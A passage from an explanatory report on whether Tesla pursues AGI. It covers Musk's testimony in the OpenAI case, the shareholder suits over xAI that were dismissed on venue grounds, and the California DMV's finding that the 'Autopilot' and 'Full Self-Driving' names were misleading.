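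Futurism called this a lie, and Lambert, who had earlier been open-minded, treated it as proof that Musk tells each audience what suits him. More charitably, a company might expect its work on robots to produce AGI eventually without having a plan called that. Musk may also have used "AGI" in two senses, one for a capable robot and another for the kind of system OpenAI is trying to build. Even so, it is hard to see why a company with no concrete plans to pursue AGI would be among the first to make it.

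Musk had a motive for his answer in court as well as for his post, though the answer may deserve more weight because lying under oath is a crime. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer was arguing that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AGI as the people he was suing. Admitting that Tesla was pursuing AGI would have helped that argument. His testimony is better evidence about Tesla's plans than about its software, since a system could have some general ability whether or not its makers intended it.

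KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI in May and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's non-profit mission, so the verdict didn't settle any question about Tesla.

### The shareholders' suits over xAI

Calling Tesla an AI company exposed Musk to a lawsuit. If Tesla's business includes building general AI, a chief executive who starts a separate company to do the same thing is competing with his employer. In June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters pension fund and two other shareholders sued him on those grounds, citing his own statements, including that AI was key to Tesla's future, according to Quartz. They also objected to his threat not to build AI products at Tesla unless he got more control of it, Electrek (2024) reports. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says*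 (2024), they called it "preposterous" that he could start a competing company and divert talent and resources to it.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) describes the allegations in more detail. The Cleveland fund and its co-plaintiffs said that Musk had hired Tesla employees for xAI, diverted microchips from Tesla and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. Rhode Island's public pension fund, which had sued three days earlier, alleged that he had usurped a corporate opportunity, meaning a business opening that belonged to Tesla, by founding xAI.

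The court never decided whether any of this was true. Hours after the Cleveland fund sued, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's legal home to Texas and to require that such suits be brought there. On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David enforced that rule and dismissed the cases. The dismissal therefore doesn't show that xAI and Tesla are in different businesses. About two weeks later, Musk denied under oath that Tesla was pursuing AGI, which would help him if shareholders raised the same claims in Texas.

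### California and the name "Full Self-Driving"

In November 2023, a month after the Baby AGI remark, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla over two other names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the judge found that both names were misleading and broke state law. Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

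Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla argued the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The judge was not persuaded, and wrote that the use of "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the DMV would suspend its licence to sell. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it avoided the suspension by dropping the "Autopilot" marketing.

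The DMV did not consider "Baby AGI", which Tesla has never used as a product name. A buyer who thinks her car drives itself may stop watching the road. Believing that it has a small general intelligence may only lead her to pay too much for the car or for Tesla's shares. The DMV could also compare "Full Self-Driving" with what the cars did, and it found that they could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published the advertisements and still couldn't in December 2025. To rule on "Baby AGI" in the same way, an official would first have to choose a definition of AGI, and the same car would rate very differently depending on the choice.
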